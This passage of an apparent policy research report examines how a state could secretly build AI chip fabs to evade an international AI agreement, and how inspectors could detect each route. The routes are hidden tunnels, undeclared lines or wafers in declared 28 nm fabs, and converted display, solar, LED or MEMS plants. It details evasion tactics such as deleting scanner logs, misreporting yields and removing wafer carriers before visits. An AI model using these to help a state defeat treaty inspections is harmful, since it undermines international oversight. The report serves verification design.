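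Entrances need roads that can carry heavy trucks. The small line would also need perhaps 20,000 m³ of concrete for its lining and floors, or 2,500 mixer loads, so a builder at a remote site would probably mix it there. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), an American think tank, identified a probable concrete plant at Pickaxe Mountain, along with equipment for spraying concrete onto tunnel walls. Drilling crews need housing and about 200 tonnes of explosives, assuming a kilogram per cubic metre of rock. For safety, the explosives have to be kept in a separate store away from the tunnels.

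Analysts can find such a site quickly if they are watching the area. At Behjatabad in central Iran, they saw the first building work in images from December 2025 and a new road a month later. Images from April and June showed tunnels. By late November 2026, images showed at least four active entrances, a perimeter wall, checkpoints and what looked like an explosives store (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). The analysts' institute announced the find that month, less than a year after work began.

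Iran is an unusually easy case, however, because much of the country is bare rock and many analysts study its mountains for nuclear sites. In *Characterization of Underground Facilities*, a study for the American defence research agency DARPA, Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999) recommend collecting images of suspect areas as early as possible, so that later ones can show what has changed. For an AI agreement, that would mean archiving images of a state's whole territory before the deal, since the state could dig its caverns years in advance without breaking any rule.

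### Radar, seismic sensors and gravity

Happer and colleagues, who belonged to the scientific advisory group JASON, also compared methods that do not depend on seeing an entrance. One is to look for sinking ground. Soil and rock slowly close in around a tunnel, and the surface above it settles into a shallow trough. Engineers estimate its greatest depth as

S = v × A / (2.5 × i)

where A is the tunnel's cross-section, v is the share of that area lost as the ground closes in, and i sets the width of the trough and is usually about half the tunnel's depth. For a 4.25-metre tunnel 13.4 metres down in English clay, with v at 10 percent, the formula gives 8.5 cm. Happer and colleagues report that the ground there had sunk 8 cm after 504 days. Radar satellites can measure that easily by comparing the phase of the echoes from two passes.

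Hard rock closes in much less. If v were 0.1 percent for a hall 34 metres wide, 21 metres high and 100 metres deep, the surface would sink by about 6 mm. Modern radar satellites can detect a few millimetres of sinking over many passes if the ground is bare. On a steep, wooded or snowy slope, measurement errors could easily hide that signal, and in very good rock v might be ten times lower. Radar is therefore a good way to find shallow tunnels in soil, but it may not detect the small line in a mountain.

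Seismic sensors work best while crews are digging. A laser test that Happer and colleagues describe picked up a one-megawatt tunnel-boring machine through about 50 metres of ground. Most machinery in a finished facility is far quieter. By their formula, a machine that puts one watt of vibration into the ground shakes the surface at 2.5 µm/s 100 metres away and at most 0.25 µm/s a kilometre away. Geophones, which are simple ground sensors, could still record that in a quiet place, but they would have to be within about a kilometre. A fab would also be quieter than most underground plants because its builders isolate the pumps to protect the scanners from vibration. Distant earthquake stations might record some blasts, but quarries and road tunnels produce similar ones.

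Gravity surveys look more useful for finding a fab than an ordinary tunnel, because the void is so large. Happer and colleagues give a detection limit of about 1 eotvos, a unit for how quickly gravity changes over distance, for instruments on ships and aircraft. If the small line's main hall were centred 100 metres underground, it would produce a signal of about 4 eotvos at an aircraft 100 metres above the surface. A stationary instrument on the ground directly above could measure a drop in gravity of about 0.15 milligals, about 15 times its resolution. But natural variations in the rock can produce signals just as large, and the mountain's shape produces much stronger ones, which surveyors would have to subtract accurately. No satellite can measure gravity in such detail, so surveyors would need permission to fly low over the site or walk across it, and would need to know roughly where to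 look.

These methods achieved little in the search for North Korean tunnels under the border, even with access on the ground. South Korean and American teams of several hundred people used drilling, seismic listening and electromagnetic probes but found only four tunnels between 1974 and 1990. Defectors said North Korea had completed about a dozen by the 1970s. According to Happer and colleagues, defectors were the most important source of information, and the North Koreans used artillery practice to mask the sound of blasting.

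The comparison makes a hidden fab look easier than it would be. The best-known of those tunnels is about 1.6 km long and 2 metres wide and high, so digging it meant removing about 6,500 m³ of rock. Digging the space for the small line would produce 30 times as much rock, and the line would need roads for heavy equipment. The lesson about defectors probably still applies, since a couple of hundred miners and engineers would know about the site before any chipmaker arrived.

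### Why finding a tunnel is not finding a fab

Even clear images of the digging seldom show what the space is for. Happer and colleagues conclude that outsiders without plans or human sources could learn little more than a facility's rough size, shape and general function. Fordow is a good example because the images, the first interpretations of them and some of the builders' documents are public.

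An image from February 2000 shows no tunnel entrances at Fordow. By June 2004, images show two covered entrances and a spoil heap, and little changed until January 2006. Large amounts of building material had appeared by June 2007. In *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, Brannan (2009) concluded from these images that work on the enrichment plant began between January 2006 and June 2007, and that the earlier tunnels probably had another purpose. The Institute for Science and International Security, where Brannan worked, had already described the site as one of many military tunnels that Iran later converted.

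The seized archive contradicted this. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran had planned the tunnels as a plant for weapon-grade uranium from the start and may have begun construction in 2002. Analysts at the same institute had therefore misread the early work even after they knew what the site had become. The pictures were accurate, but a tunnel for centrifuges looked like any other military tunnel. Western intelligence services also had secret sources, but Albright and Pabian (2018) write in *It Fits! Qom Site Layout* that locating the site was not easy.

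Iran announced Pickaxe Mountain as a centrifuge assembly plant, but its purpose is still disputed. In *Iran’s Natanz Tunnel Complex*, Albright, Burkhard and Hannah (2022) report that a Western intelligence official claimed Iran was building an enrichment plant there, but they could not confirm this. Behjatabad could be a missile base, though the institute does not rule out a nuclear use. i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026) adds that the images do not confirm a link to the nuclear programme. In wooded country, even the digging can be hard to interpret. At Yongdok-tong, a North Korean nuclear weapons site, analysts at the American think tank CSIS could not determine the purpose of an excavation from 2002 because of trees, shadows and the camera angle.

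An operating fab would give more clues than an empty cavern. Happer and colleagues suggest attaching small sensors to power lines. The pattern of current shows when a facility is busy, and distortions in it hint at the type of equipment. They were also told of airborne instruments that can find power lines 100 metres underground, so burying the cable might not hide it. But a steady 10 megawatts would fit a data centre as well as the small production line. Chemical sensors at the exhaust shaft could be much more specific, if someone could place them there.

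Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because the data centres may be hard to detect. The same reasoning applies to buried fabs. A state may have hundreds of tunnels with a plausible military use and would resist opening all of them. Inspectors would have a much better reason to ask about a particular tunnel if a scanner were missing.

### Ways to hide the digging

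The simplest option is to use a space that already exists. A mine comes with old spoil heaps and often a place to put more rock. DUNE's crews dumped their rock in a former open pit, where rock from a secret site would attract little notice. A disused military cavern might need hardly any digging. Near Pickaxe Mountain, Iran reactivated a tunnel complex from 2007 that had been dormant for more than a decade.

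A builder who reuses an old tunnel or mine digs less but cannot choose its shape or rock. A hall as narrow as Fordow's would have to be 385 metres long to hold the small line's cleanroom on one floor, and few old tunnels are 21 metres high. Widening them produces spoil, though less than digging a new site. Old mines may also have water and corrosive gases, and other governments may already have the larger military sites on a list. The 816 plant, for instance, has ample room for the small line but is now a tourist attraction.

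A civil project used as cover would explain the trucks, the concrete plant and the explosives. The small line needs about as much excavation as 1.5 km of high-speed railway tunnel, and China has more than 20,000 km of railway tunnels. A hydropower project would be even better cover. One machine hall at the Baihetan power station has a volume of about 1.3 million m³ by its outer dimensions, over six times the small line's total excavation.

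Inspectors could compare the spoil with the project's declared design. Adding the small line to a project of 500,000 m³ would increase the spoil by 40 percent, which they should notice. In a project of 2 million m³, the increase would be 10 percent, which they would probably miss because the swell factor alone can vary from about 1.3 to 1.7 and contractors use some of the rock for concrete. The main drawback is that the project's designers, surveyors and contractors would see an unexplained cavern and have to accept it. The secret schedule would also depend on a public one.

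Cut-and-cover is the quickest method. Builders dig an open pit, put up a concrete building inside it and cover the roof with soil. They need no miners and can choose whatever layout suits the fab. However, satellites can see the open pit and its exact outline for months, whereas they never see the outline of a cavern. The centrifuge halls at the main Natanz site lie only eight metres down, and the world learned of them in 2002, while Iran was still building them. A few metres of soil also give little protection against modern bombs.

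A state could put up a large shed first and dig beneath its roof. The roof would hide the outline of the pit, but trucks would still have to remove some 300,000 m³ of spoil unless the builder could use it nearby, and the state would need a believable commercial use for the shed. If that use could also account for the fab's power, water and chemicals, the state might not need to dig at all.

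## Hiding advanced production inside a declared mature-node fab

An existing chip fab has a public explanation for its power supply, chemical deliveries, exhaust ducts and trained engineers. If it makes 28 nm chips for cars and appliances, the state only has to hide the difference between that work and making AI processors. McGuire's testimony to the US Congress, *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), reports that almost 60 percent of the mature-node fabs that started production worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China.

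An agreement might not require inspections of these plants. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers facilities "producing or potentially producing AI chips" and leaves the definition to an annex. A 28 nm plant would probably fall outside the definition if the annex went by the node a fab declares, but most would fall inside if it went by what the fab's machines can do.

### What a 28 nm line shares with a 7 nm line

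The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with China, published a report in October 2025. *Selling the Forges of the Future* uses the term "node-agnostic" for tools that work for both old and new generations of chips. These include many etchers, deposition tools, implanters and cleaning tools, and some immersion scanners. Just over three dozen other types of tool are useful only for advanced chips, and US rules bar their export to anywhere in China.

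The most important shared machine is the scanner. ASML's NXT:1980i suits a 28 nm fab, but with multi-patterning it can also make 7 nm chips. The committee adds that ASML's newer immersion models can reach 5 nm, though probably at reduced yields.

| | 28 nm | 7 nm without EUV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors | Flat | Upright fins |
| Exposures per wafer | about 45 | about 100 |
| Exposures that need an immersion scanner | about 12 | about 50 |
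| Permitted misalignment between critical layers | about 8 nm | about 3 nm |
| Atomic-layer deposition | A few steps, mainly for the gate insulator | Many steps, including the side-wall coatings used in multi-patterning |
| Measurement | Mostly optical tools and electron microscopes | The same tools used far more often, plus electron-beam inspection |
| EUV scanners | None | None |

The 7 nm total comes from a count of lithography steps by Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute. The other numbers are rough estimates.

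Overlay has to be tighter at 7 nm because neighbouring lines may come from different exposures, so any misalignment changes the gap between them. The fab therefore measures more wafers and corrects the scanner more often. The fab also needs more atomic-layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time and so coats the sides of a fin as evenly as its top.

Few of these differences alone would reveal a hidden fab. Many 28 nm fabs already use atomic-layer deposition machines, so an inspector would have to notice that a plant had too many of them. An EUV scanner would be impossible to explain, but a process like SMIC's doesn't need one. A 28 nm fab might have to add about 30 machines to make 7 nm chips in small numbers, compared with the 150 machines in a small line. The figure of 30 is a guess, and it assumes that the fab's existing scanners are good enough.

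### An undeclared line in a separate hall

The simplest way is to put a small but complete production line behind a wall. Suppose the declared fab starts 40,000 wafers a month, has 40,000 m² of cleanroom and draws about 80 MW on average. The hidden hall would add 5,000 m² and 10 MW, increasing each by about an eighth. The extra electricity use would be weak evidence of a hidden line because power use per wafer varies widely between fabs. TSMC's Arizona fab, for example, uses about twice as much per wafer as the company's average.

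If the state puts advanced production in a separate hall, the declared fab's logs, masks and wafers can all be genuine, and most of its staff would have nothing to report. But the state would need all 150 tools and about 350 people for the hidden hall.

A cheaper version would hide only the 30 or so extra machines, in a room of perhaps 1,000 m². Wafers would go to that room for the advanced steps and be processed on the declared tools for everything else. The room would be much easier to disguise, for instance as a development laboratory, but the wafers would have to pass through the declared hall.

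### Advanced wafers on declared tools

At yields like SMIC's, 700 wafers a month would make about 100,000 H100-class processors a year. The next table shows the effect of secretly replacing 700 of a 40,000-wafer fab's 28 nm wafers with 7 nm ones. The figures are based on a 28 nm wafer spending two months in the fab, a 7 nm wafer spending three, and each carrier holding 25 wafers.

| Monthly figure, except carriers | 28 nm wafers | 7 nm wafers | Share at 7 nm |
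| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers started | 39,300 | 700 | 1.75% |
| All exposures | 1,770,000 | 70,000 | 3.8% |
| Immersion exposures | 470,000 | 35,000 | 6.9% |
| Carriers in the fab at any time | 3,140 | 84 | 2.6% |

The hidden wafers' share of the immersion scanners' work is four times their share of the fab's wafers. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, but they compare SMIC's method with EUV. The gap between 7 nm and 28 nm is wider because most 28 nm layers need only one exposure and many can be exposed on older scanners.

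Replacing the 700 wafers adds about 27,000 immersion exposures a month. That scanner time could have processed another 2,200 wafers at 28 nm. If its scanners were already fully booked, the fab would look about 5 percent less productive than it should, which a manager could easily blame on maintenance or a difficult product.

The state could also make AI chips at 28 nm. Based on the estimates for old graphics chips, making 100,000 H100-equivalents a year would take 1,700 to 3,400 wafers a month, or 4 to 9 percent of this fab's output. The fab would need no new machines or unusual process. Inspectors who checked only that the plant ran a 28 nm process would find nothing wrong.

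### Under-reported output

A fab can also leave wafers out of its books. If it starts 40,000 a month and reports 39,300, it has to explain where 700 blank wafers went. Fabs use many wafers to test and clean their machines, perhaps one for every five they sell. On that assumption, the missing 700 would be about 9 percent of the test wafers, so the fab could claim that it had scrapped them after using them for tests.

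Misreporting the yield is harder to catch. Suppose an agreement let a fab make some AI chips, as long as inspectors counted them. At 1,000 wafers a month and 63 large dies per wafer, a fab that reported a 20 percent yield but achieved 25 percent would gain about 38,000 unreported processors a year. It would use no extra wafers, chemicals or scanner time. Inspectors would have to watch the electrical tests and see the rejected chips destroyed, especially since some faulty chips are still usable.

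The label on a process can also mislead. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, report that the memory maker CXMT relabeled a process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm, just outside the American limit. A new method of calculating feature size in the 2023 rules also put the process outside the limit, although CXMT had not changed how it made the chips. An agreement would need to define advanced chips by features that inspectors can measure.

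### Two SMIC buildings and a bridge

American export controls have already had to distinguish advanced fabs from mature ones. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis describe two neighbouring SMIC buildings joined by a wafer bridge, an overhead track that can carry wafers automatically between them. One building makes advanced chips and is on the US Entity List, so American suppliers generally need a licence to sell to it. The other could import tools that suit both old and new processes because it officially ran only older ones. Patel and colleagues regard the two buildings as effectively one fab with a continuous cleanroom.

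The wording of US export controls made this kind of concealment possible. *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge of the controls, treats each building as a separate facility, even when the buildings share an owner and an address. If a building contains one restricted line, the controls cover the whole building, but they do not automatically cover the building next door. For a site with 14 nm production in one building and 28 nm in another, the agency advises exporters to check carefully which building they are supplying.

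Patel and colleagues report the bridge and the buildings' different legal treatment, and they infer that SMIC shares restricted work across the bridge. The inference is reasonable, since chipmakers often link neighbouring fabs so that wafers can use whichever machine is free. But they present no wafer records or other direct evidence that advanced wafers used tools in the unrestricted building. They also point to an unlisted company, Pengjin, which was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed, Huawei-linked maker of advanced chips. That is weaker evidence, because there is no reported bridge between the two sites.

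The House committee reported that Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, "purportedly" for mature-node fabs, while export restrictions cut orders for two newer models to zero. It also reported that American toolmaker Lam Research sold about $900 million less in 2024 to Chinese companies then under restrictions, but that its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suggests that newer companies were buying in place of the restricted ones.

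These figures show that unrestricted firms bought a great deal of equipment that could make advanced chips, but not where the machines ended up. The committee says only that Chinese firms "could be diverting" scanners to advanced production, and it did not investigate whether any toolmaker had broken the law. Some buyers may simply have been stocking up before the rules tightened.

McGuire goes further, telling Congress that evidence suggests several SMIC sites publicly described as 28 nm fabs are pushing well below that node. If true, this would be close to the cheating considered here, but his testimony does not give the evidence.

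About five weeks after the SemiAnalysis article, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on more chipmaking equipment and clarified the controls on certain software keys, which unlock items such as software tools. Fedasiuk and Torres say the rule targeted software that helps DUV scanners do multi-patterning. They call the changes meaningful but insufficient, partly because Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own ways to make 7 nm chips on older machines.

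The SMIC case is more useful for writing rules than for learning how a state might fool inspectors, because SMIC did not have to hide the bridge and the export controls did not provide for inspectors inside to open the carriers crossing it. An AI agreement could avoid the problem by treating a whole campus as one site, including warehouses and neighbouring companies' fabs.

### What inspectors could check

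Design information verification would be the main defence against a separate hall. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this at nuclear sites. States submit floor plans, and inspectors compare them with the building by eye and by using simple measuring tools and satellite images. They sometimes use equipment that can detect altered rooms or nearby underground spaces. In a fab, they could also follow the air ducts and pipes, which would make a 5,000 m² hall hard to miss.

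The IAEA makes these visits during construction as well as afterwards, but most fabs under an AI agreement would already be built, so inspectors would have to rely on old drawings from the state they were checking. A 1,000 m² room of extra tools is also a much smaller target, at 2.5 percent of the cleanroom. The fab could openly declare it as a laboratory, and inspectors would then need to know which machines were inside and what they were for.

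A tool inventory would help inspectors detect hidden advanced production. They could record each machine's serial number and compare the fab's equipment with its declared output. If an immersion scanner runs at half its theoretical speed, a 28 nm fab making 40,000 wafers a month needs about five. If a plant had ten, inspectors would have reason to ask what the others were for. The roughly 90 scanners that Chinese companies bought in 2024 would equip 18 fabs of this size, although some went to memory makers and others may be spares.

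An inventory cannot show how a fab uses a tool that works for both mature and advanced nodes. A 7 nm run of 700 wafers needs about a third of one scanner's yearly output, so a plant with five scanners could probably fit it in. The list of advanced-only tools would also need regular updates, because companies can design machines that fall just outside a technical limit. The House committee wants American exporters to put location trackers on suitable tools. The trackers would make the tools harder to move to another site but would not reveal what they were making. Chinese-made machines would need the same trackers.

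Scanner logs would give much more detail. A scanner records which wafer it exposed, when, and with which mask, the patterned plate that the light passes through. A 7 nm chip takes about 100 exposures, each normally with its own mask, which is about twice as many masks as a 28 nm chip uses. The type of chip may also be obvious from the mask, because an H100-sized die almost fills the largest area a scanner can expose, whereas the mask for a small car chip repeats the same pattern many times.

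But the fab controls those logs and could delete the hidden exposures. At 300 wafers an hour, 35,000 exposures take about 117 hours a month. Spread over five scanners, that is 23 hours each, or 3 percent of the month, which would pass for maintenance. Masks are easy to carry out of the building, and a design split into smaller dies would look less suspicious. Baker suggests putting monitoring instruments on the machines or their power supplies. A sealed counter owned by the inspectors would be harder to falsify than the fab's own records, though the inspectors would have to keep checking that nobody had bypassed it.

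Wafer and chemical balances compare what the fab buys with what it makes, stores and throws away, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. This method works unusually well for uranium and plutonium, which are rare and radioactive. It works less well for a fab, because silicon wafers are common and most of the chemicals end up as waste.

Replacing 700 wafers would raise the use of immersion resist by about 5 percent and electricity by perhaps 3 percent. New products could easily mask those changes, as could rework, in which the fab strips a badly printed layer and prints it again. A complete small line would be easier to detect because it would add about 10 percent to the immersion exposures. Inspectors might learn more by looking for chemicals that no 28 nm process uses, but the fab would need only small amounts and could bring them in secretly.

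Inspectors could also examine the wafers themselves. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes sampling chips partway through production, mainly to check that they contain any required control features. The same samples would reveal advanced transistors, because an electron microscope can easily tell fins from flat ones. For a single visit, Baker's sampling formula becomes

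n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

where n is the number of samples, p is the desired chance of finding at least one violation, M is the number of illicit items and N is the total. With 84 illicit carriers among about 3,220, inspectors would need to open 87 at random for a 90 percent chance of finding one. That seems a manageable day or two of work, provided they could choose from every carrier in the fab.

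The operator's best response would be to remove the 84 carriers, which would fit in a delivery van, before inspectors arrive. Short-notice visits and continuous monitoring of the exits would make this harder. Hiding the carriers would also ruin some chips, because several production steps have to follow each other within hours. Frequent sampling could therefore lead a cheater to use a fully separate hall, which would keep the wafers apart but be easier to find.

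Checking what leaves a fab would be less useful than it was for missile factories. Under one arms control treaty, American and Soviet monitors lived beside each other's missile factories and checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. A month's output of 8,300 H100-sized dies weighs about 12 kilograms, and the legal wafers leaving the same fab look similar from the outside, so inspectors would have to follow individual wafers from start to finish. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this with chain-of-custody records, in which companies document every transfer and storage of components.

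### Trade secrets

Chipmakers would object to much of this, because inspectors could learn their process settings from scanner logs, their customers' designs from masks, and their yields from test results. A rival company could use all three, and inspectors might have links to one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that protecting commercial secrets was also an issue in nuclear negotiations. Under some treaties, the inspected side escorted the inspectors, controlled where they went and supplied some of their equipment, which the inspectors could test for tampering.

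*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) suggests using neutral third-party verifiers and sharing data in ways that keep the sensitive parts private. The paper is mainly about chip tampering, but its proposals could also apply to secret production. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends the strictest checks for the most critical chips. This is a problem for detecting hidden production because a 28 nm fab making car parts would normally count as low priority.

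Cryptography could answer part of the objection. Each day, the fab would give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes them. Inspectors would later choose a few entries at random, and the fab would reveal only those. This would stop the fab from rewriting its records after learning which ones inspectors wanted, but the records could still have been false from the start. An instrument could also report only whether a wafer had features below a certain size. That would protect the design, but it wouldn't detect an AI chip made at 28 nm.

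Inspections could also disrupt production. Baker notes that a full inventory at a large nuclear site can take up to ten inspectors one or two weeks, and that such sites tend to shut down for it. A fab with thousands of half-finished wafers cannot stop for that long without losing some of them. Baker estimates that AI inspections would be affordable, but assumes that inspectors can verify production without interrupting it and warns that costs could otherwise be much higher.

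The House committee wants toolmakers to inspect their customers' fabs and confirm that their machines make only permitted chips. Their engineers already visit to maintain the equipment, so this would expose fewer new secrets. According to McGuire, firms from American allies still have staff on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities. However, the five largest toolmakers earned 39 percent of their 2024 revenue in China, which gives them little reason to look for violations. A service engineer may also see only one machine and closed wafer carriers.

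The fab's own employees would know more. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification for large-scale AI computing. They caution that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Running advanced wafers on declared tools would probably need fewer new staff than a separate line, but engineers who were not part of the plan would see traces of it. For example, a lithography engineer would notice a product that needed twice the usual number of masks.

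The nuclear record gives some reason to think that regular inspections deter cheating at declared sites. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, though Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to. But the same system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. A state that expected inspectors to open its wafer carriers might therefore prefer a factory that does not officially make chips.

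## Display, LED, solar and MEMS plants as cover

Makers of displays, LEDs, solar cells and MEMS (tiny mechanical devices etched into silicon, such as the motion sensors in phones) all deposit thin films, and most work in cleanrooms. An AI agreement might leave out their plants because their declared products are not processors. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is broadly worded, but few governments would read it as including a solar factory.

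A display, LED, solar or MEMS plant would mainly provide a cover story for the building, the power supply and some of the chemicals. A hidden process at a mature-node chip fab could use most of the fab's existing tools, but few machines in these four industries can handle a 300 mm chip wafer. The state would therefore have to bring in nearly all of the small line's 150 tools and put them in a separate hall.

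### How each product compares with a chip

A liquid-crystal display factory builds a grid of thin-film transistors on a sheet of glass, one for each coloured dot. It deposits and patterns films of metal, insulator and silicon much as a chip fab does, but with five to fifteen exposures instead of about a hundred. It then seals liquid crystal between this sheet and a second one with red, green and blue filters, and cuts the result into panels.

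A 5.5-generation display plant uses glass sheets of about 1.3 by 1.5 metres, and the largest sheets today measure 2.9 by 3.4 metres. Toolmakers design every robot and chamber around these sheets, so the machines can't process wafers without major changes. The exposure machines would be no use even then, because the finest lines they print are nearly 40 times as wide as those an immersion scanner prints in one exposure.

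LED makers grow gallium nitride crystals on sapphire wafers, usually 100 or 150 mm across. A vapour containing gallium reacts with ammonia in a reactor at around 1,000°C, and traces of other elements set the colour and conductivity. A few lithography and etching steps then expose the contacts, and a laser cuts the wafer into thousands of LEDs. A plant that also makes red LEDs may use arsine, which would help explain the presence of one of a chip fab's most dangerous gases. But LED plants use tonnes of ammonia, and even traces of it damage photoresist, so a chip hall hidden in one would need its own air supply and strong chemical filters.

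Solar cells are the simplest of the four products. The manufacturer roughens a thin square of silicon to reduce reflection, diffuses phosphorus or boron into the surface, coats it with insulating films, screen-prints silver contacts and fires the cell in a furnace. Most lines use no lithography, but a large plant has enough traffic to hide the small line's 6 to 10 deliveries a week. At about 11 watts per cell, a plant making 5 gigawatts of cells a year uses 1.25 million silicon squares a day, which weigh some 17 tonnes.

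Of these four products, MEMS are the most similar to chips. In a typical motion sensor, a block of silicon hangs on thin springs, and electrodes measure how far it moves. The manufacturer cuts deep trenches by switching every few seconds between a gas that etches the silicon and one that protects the trench walls. It then dissolves the oxide under the moving part and bonds a second wafer on top as a lid. Memory makers use the same kind of etching to make the vertical connections through an HBM stack, and packaging firms also thin and bond wafers.

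The main mismatch between a MEMS plant and a hidden chip fab is wafer size. Most MEMS plants use 200 mm wafers, which by the die formula hold only 23 H100-sized dies, compared with 63 on a 300 mm wafer. The bigger problem is tools, because ASML builds its immersion scanners for 300 mm wafers and the chip industry had largely moved to that size well before it reached 28 nm. A few newer MEMS plants use 300 mm wafers and would make much better cover.

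Even where the tools match, sharing them would risk contaminating the chips. Many MEMS and solar manufacturers etch silicon with potassium hydroxide, and stray potassium ions can change the voltage at which a transistor switches. LED makers often use gold, which spreads quickly through hot silicon and makes transistors leak current.

The next table compares a 7 nm line without EUV to typical plants in the four cover industries. The figures for the cover industries are rough estimates, and individual plants vary widely.

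| | 7 nm small line | Display | LED | Solar | MEMS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall air (ISO class) | about 5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8, or ordinary factory air | 5–6 |
| Floor vibration | VC-D to VC-E | VC-B to VC-C | VC-A to VC-B | No special limit | VC-C to VC-D |
| Height and subfab | Up to 21 m on four levels | Several tall production floors, with pumps below | One or two floors, rarely a full subfab | One large hall, no subfab | Ordinary height, partial subfab |
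| Finest printed lines | about 40 nm per exposure | 1.5–3 µm | 1–5 µm | Usually no lithography | 0.5–2 µm |
| Main gases and chemicals | Dozens, including silane, arsine and tungsten hexafluoride | Silane, ammonia, phosphine, metal etchants | Ammonia, hydrogen, gallium compounds | Silane, ammonia, hydrofluoric acid | Fluorinated etch gases, hydrofluoric acid |
| Fresh water per day | 1,000–2,000 m³ | 10,000–30,000 m³ | 500–2,000 m³ | 2,000–10,000 m³, much of it purified less | 500–2,000 m³ |
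| Power | about 10 MW | 50–150 MW | 5–20 MW | 20–70 MW | 5–15 MW |
| Substrate | 300 mm silicon wafers | Glass sheets up to 3.4 m long | 100–150 mm sapphire wafers | Silicon squares up to 210 mm wide | 150–200 mm silicon wafers |

Display plants have by far the most room to spare. The small line needs about 19,000 m² across all its levels, which is 4 percent of the floor space in a complex that TSMC is buying from the Taiwanese display maker AUO. The line would add only 7 to 20 percent to a display plant's power use, but could double a MEMS plant's.

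### What chipmakers have done with old plants

Taiwanese display makers have been closing older lines that cannot compete with larger ones, and chip companies want the buildings. On 15 August 2024, TSMC agreed to buy a plant in Tainan from the display maker Innolux for NT$17.14 billion ($530.6 million), according to the Taipei Times (2024). Innolux had shut down the display line at the end of 2023 (TrendForce, 2024). The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Invests 850 Billion KRW to Acquire Innolux Factory Under Foxconn* reports a plan to dismantle the old equipment and install packaging tools.

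TSMC opened the converted plant on 2 April 2025, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan chip giant expands CoWoS capacity with AP8 facility* (2025). TrendForce (2025) reported around then that tool installation could begin in April and mass production in the second half of the year. The plant could therefore receive its first tools less than eight months after the purchase, whereas a newly dug cavern would need a little over two years from the first blast.

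Micron, the American memory maker, also bought a site in Tainan and one in Taichung from AUO in August 2024, for a combined NT$8.1 billion (LEDinside, *AUO to sell 2 plants to Micron Taiwan for NT$8.1 billion*). The Tainan plants had made colour filters for displays, and Micron planned to test memory wafers there. The Taichung site belonged to AUO's solar subsidiary and accounted for NT$700 million of the total, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Micron bought a second building from the same subsidiary in February 2025, bringing the price of the two solar buildings to NT$3.75 billion (TrendForce, *Taiwanese Panel Maker AUO Cashes In*, 2025).

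The best example of a plant converted to making chips is at Kunitomi in southern Japan, where Solar Frontier had made thin-film solar modules. Semiconductor Today's *ROHM acquiring Kunitomi Plant from Solar Frontier* (2023) reports that the chipmaker Rohm reached a basic agreement in July 2023 to buy the plant. Rohm completed the purchase that November for an undisclosed price, and gives the floor area as about 230,000 m² (ROHM, 2023). According to Toshiba (2023), Rohm and its subsidiary Lapis planned to invest 289.2 billion yen, about $2 billion at the time, in producing silicon carbide power chips and wafers at Kunitomi. Power chips switch large currents in cars and chargers, and their features are much larger than those of a processor.

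Most of the later buyers have been packaging and testing firms. In November 2025, Powertech agreed to buy AUO's L3C plant in Hsinchu for NT$6.9 billion (Kuo and Li, *AUO's Hsinchu exit comes ahead of a major OLED supply shift*). SPIL bought Innolux's Fab 2 in March 2026 (Kuo, *Innolux sells Fab 2 to SPIL*, 2026), and ASE bought an AUO plant in Kaohsiung that July for NT$6.3 billion (Kuo, *AUO sells two plants in two days*, 2026). In September, the hard drive maker Western Digital agreed to pay NT$8.75 billion for AUO's Singapore plant (TrendForce, *AUO Sells Singapore Plant to Western Digital for NT$8.75B*, 2026).

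The largest sale came on 29 October 2026, when TSMC announced it would pay AUO NT$38.8 billion, about $1.2 billion, for nine buildings in Taichung. Sean (2026), in *TSMC pays NT$38.8B for AUO's Taichung display plant*, calculates that this is 67 percent more per square metre than TSMC paid Innolux. At the AUO price, enough floor space for the small line would cost about $53 million. TSMC has not announced what it will make there, but in August TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Two AUO Fabs Worth TWD 30B+* (2026) cited sources who expected advanced packaging.

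A building that suits one buyer may not suit another. Sean reports that AUO cancelled the sale of its Huaya plant to Quanta, a server maker, after they could not agree on the plant's specifications and handover dates. SPIL agreed to buy it about a month later, according to DIGITIMES's *友達華亞廠閃電換手新買家 197億元賣給矽品、處分利益104億元* (2026).

None of these buyers has announced a plan to make leading-edge logic or DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, in a former display or solar plant. When Micron wanted more space to make DRAM in Taiwan, it agreed to take over an existing chip fab from Powerchip, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Sean explains that a display cleanroom is not clean enough for chips or packaging, and that TSMC will have to strip the Taichung site and rework its air and utilities before installing tools.

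This is good evidence that packaging fits into a display plant, but weaker evidence that logic doesn't fit, because a company that spends billions on tools has little reason to risk its yield to save money on the building. A state might accept a worse building for secrecy, and would need to upgrade only 5,000 m² of cleanroom. It could put the line on the ground floor, give the scanners their own foundations and build a cleaner room inside the existing one. That seems feasible, though nobody is publicly known to have done it for a 7 nm process.

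### What the cover would have to produce

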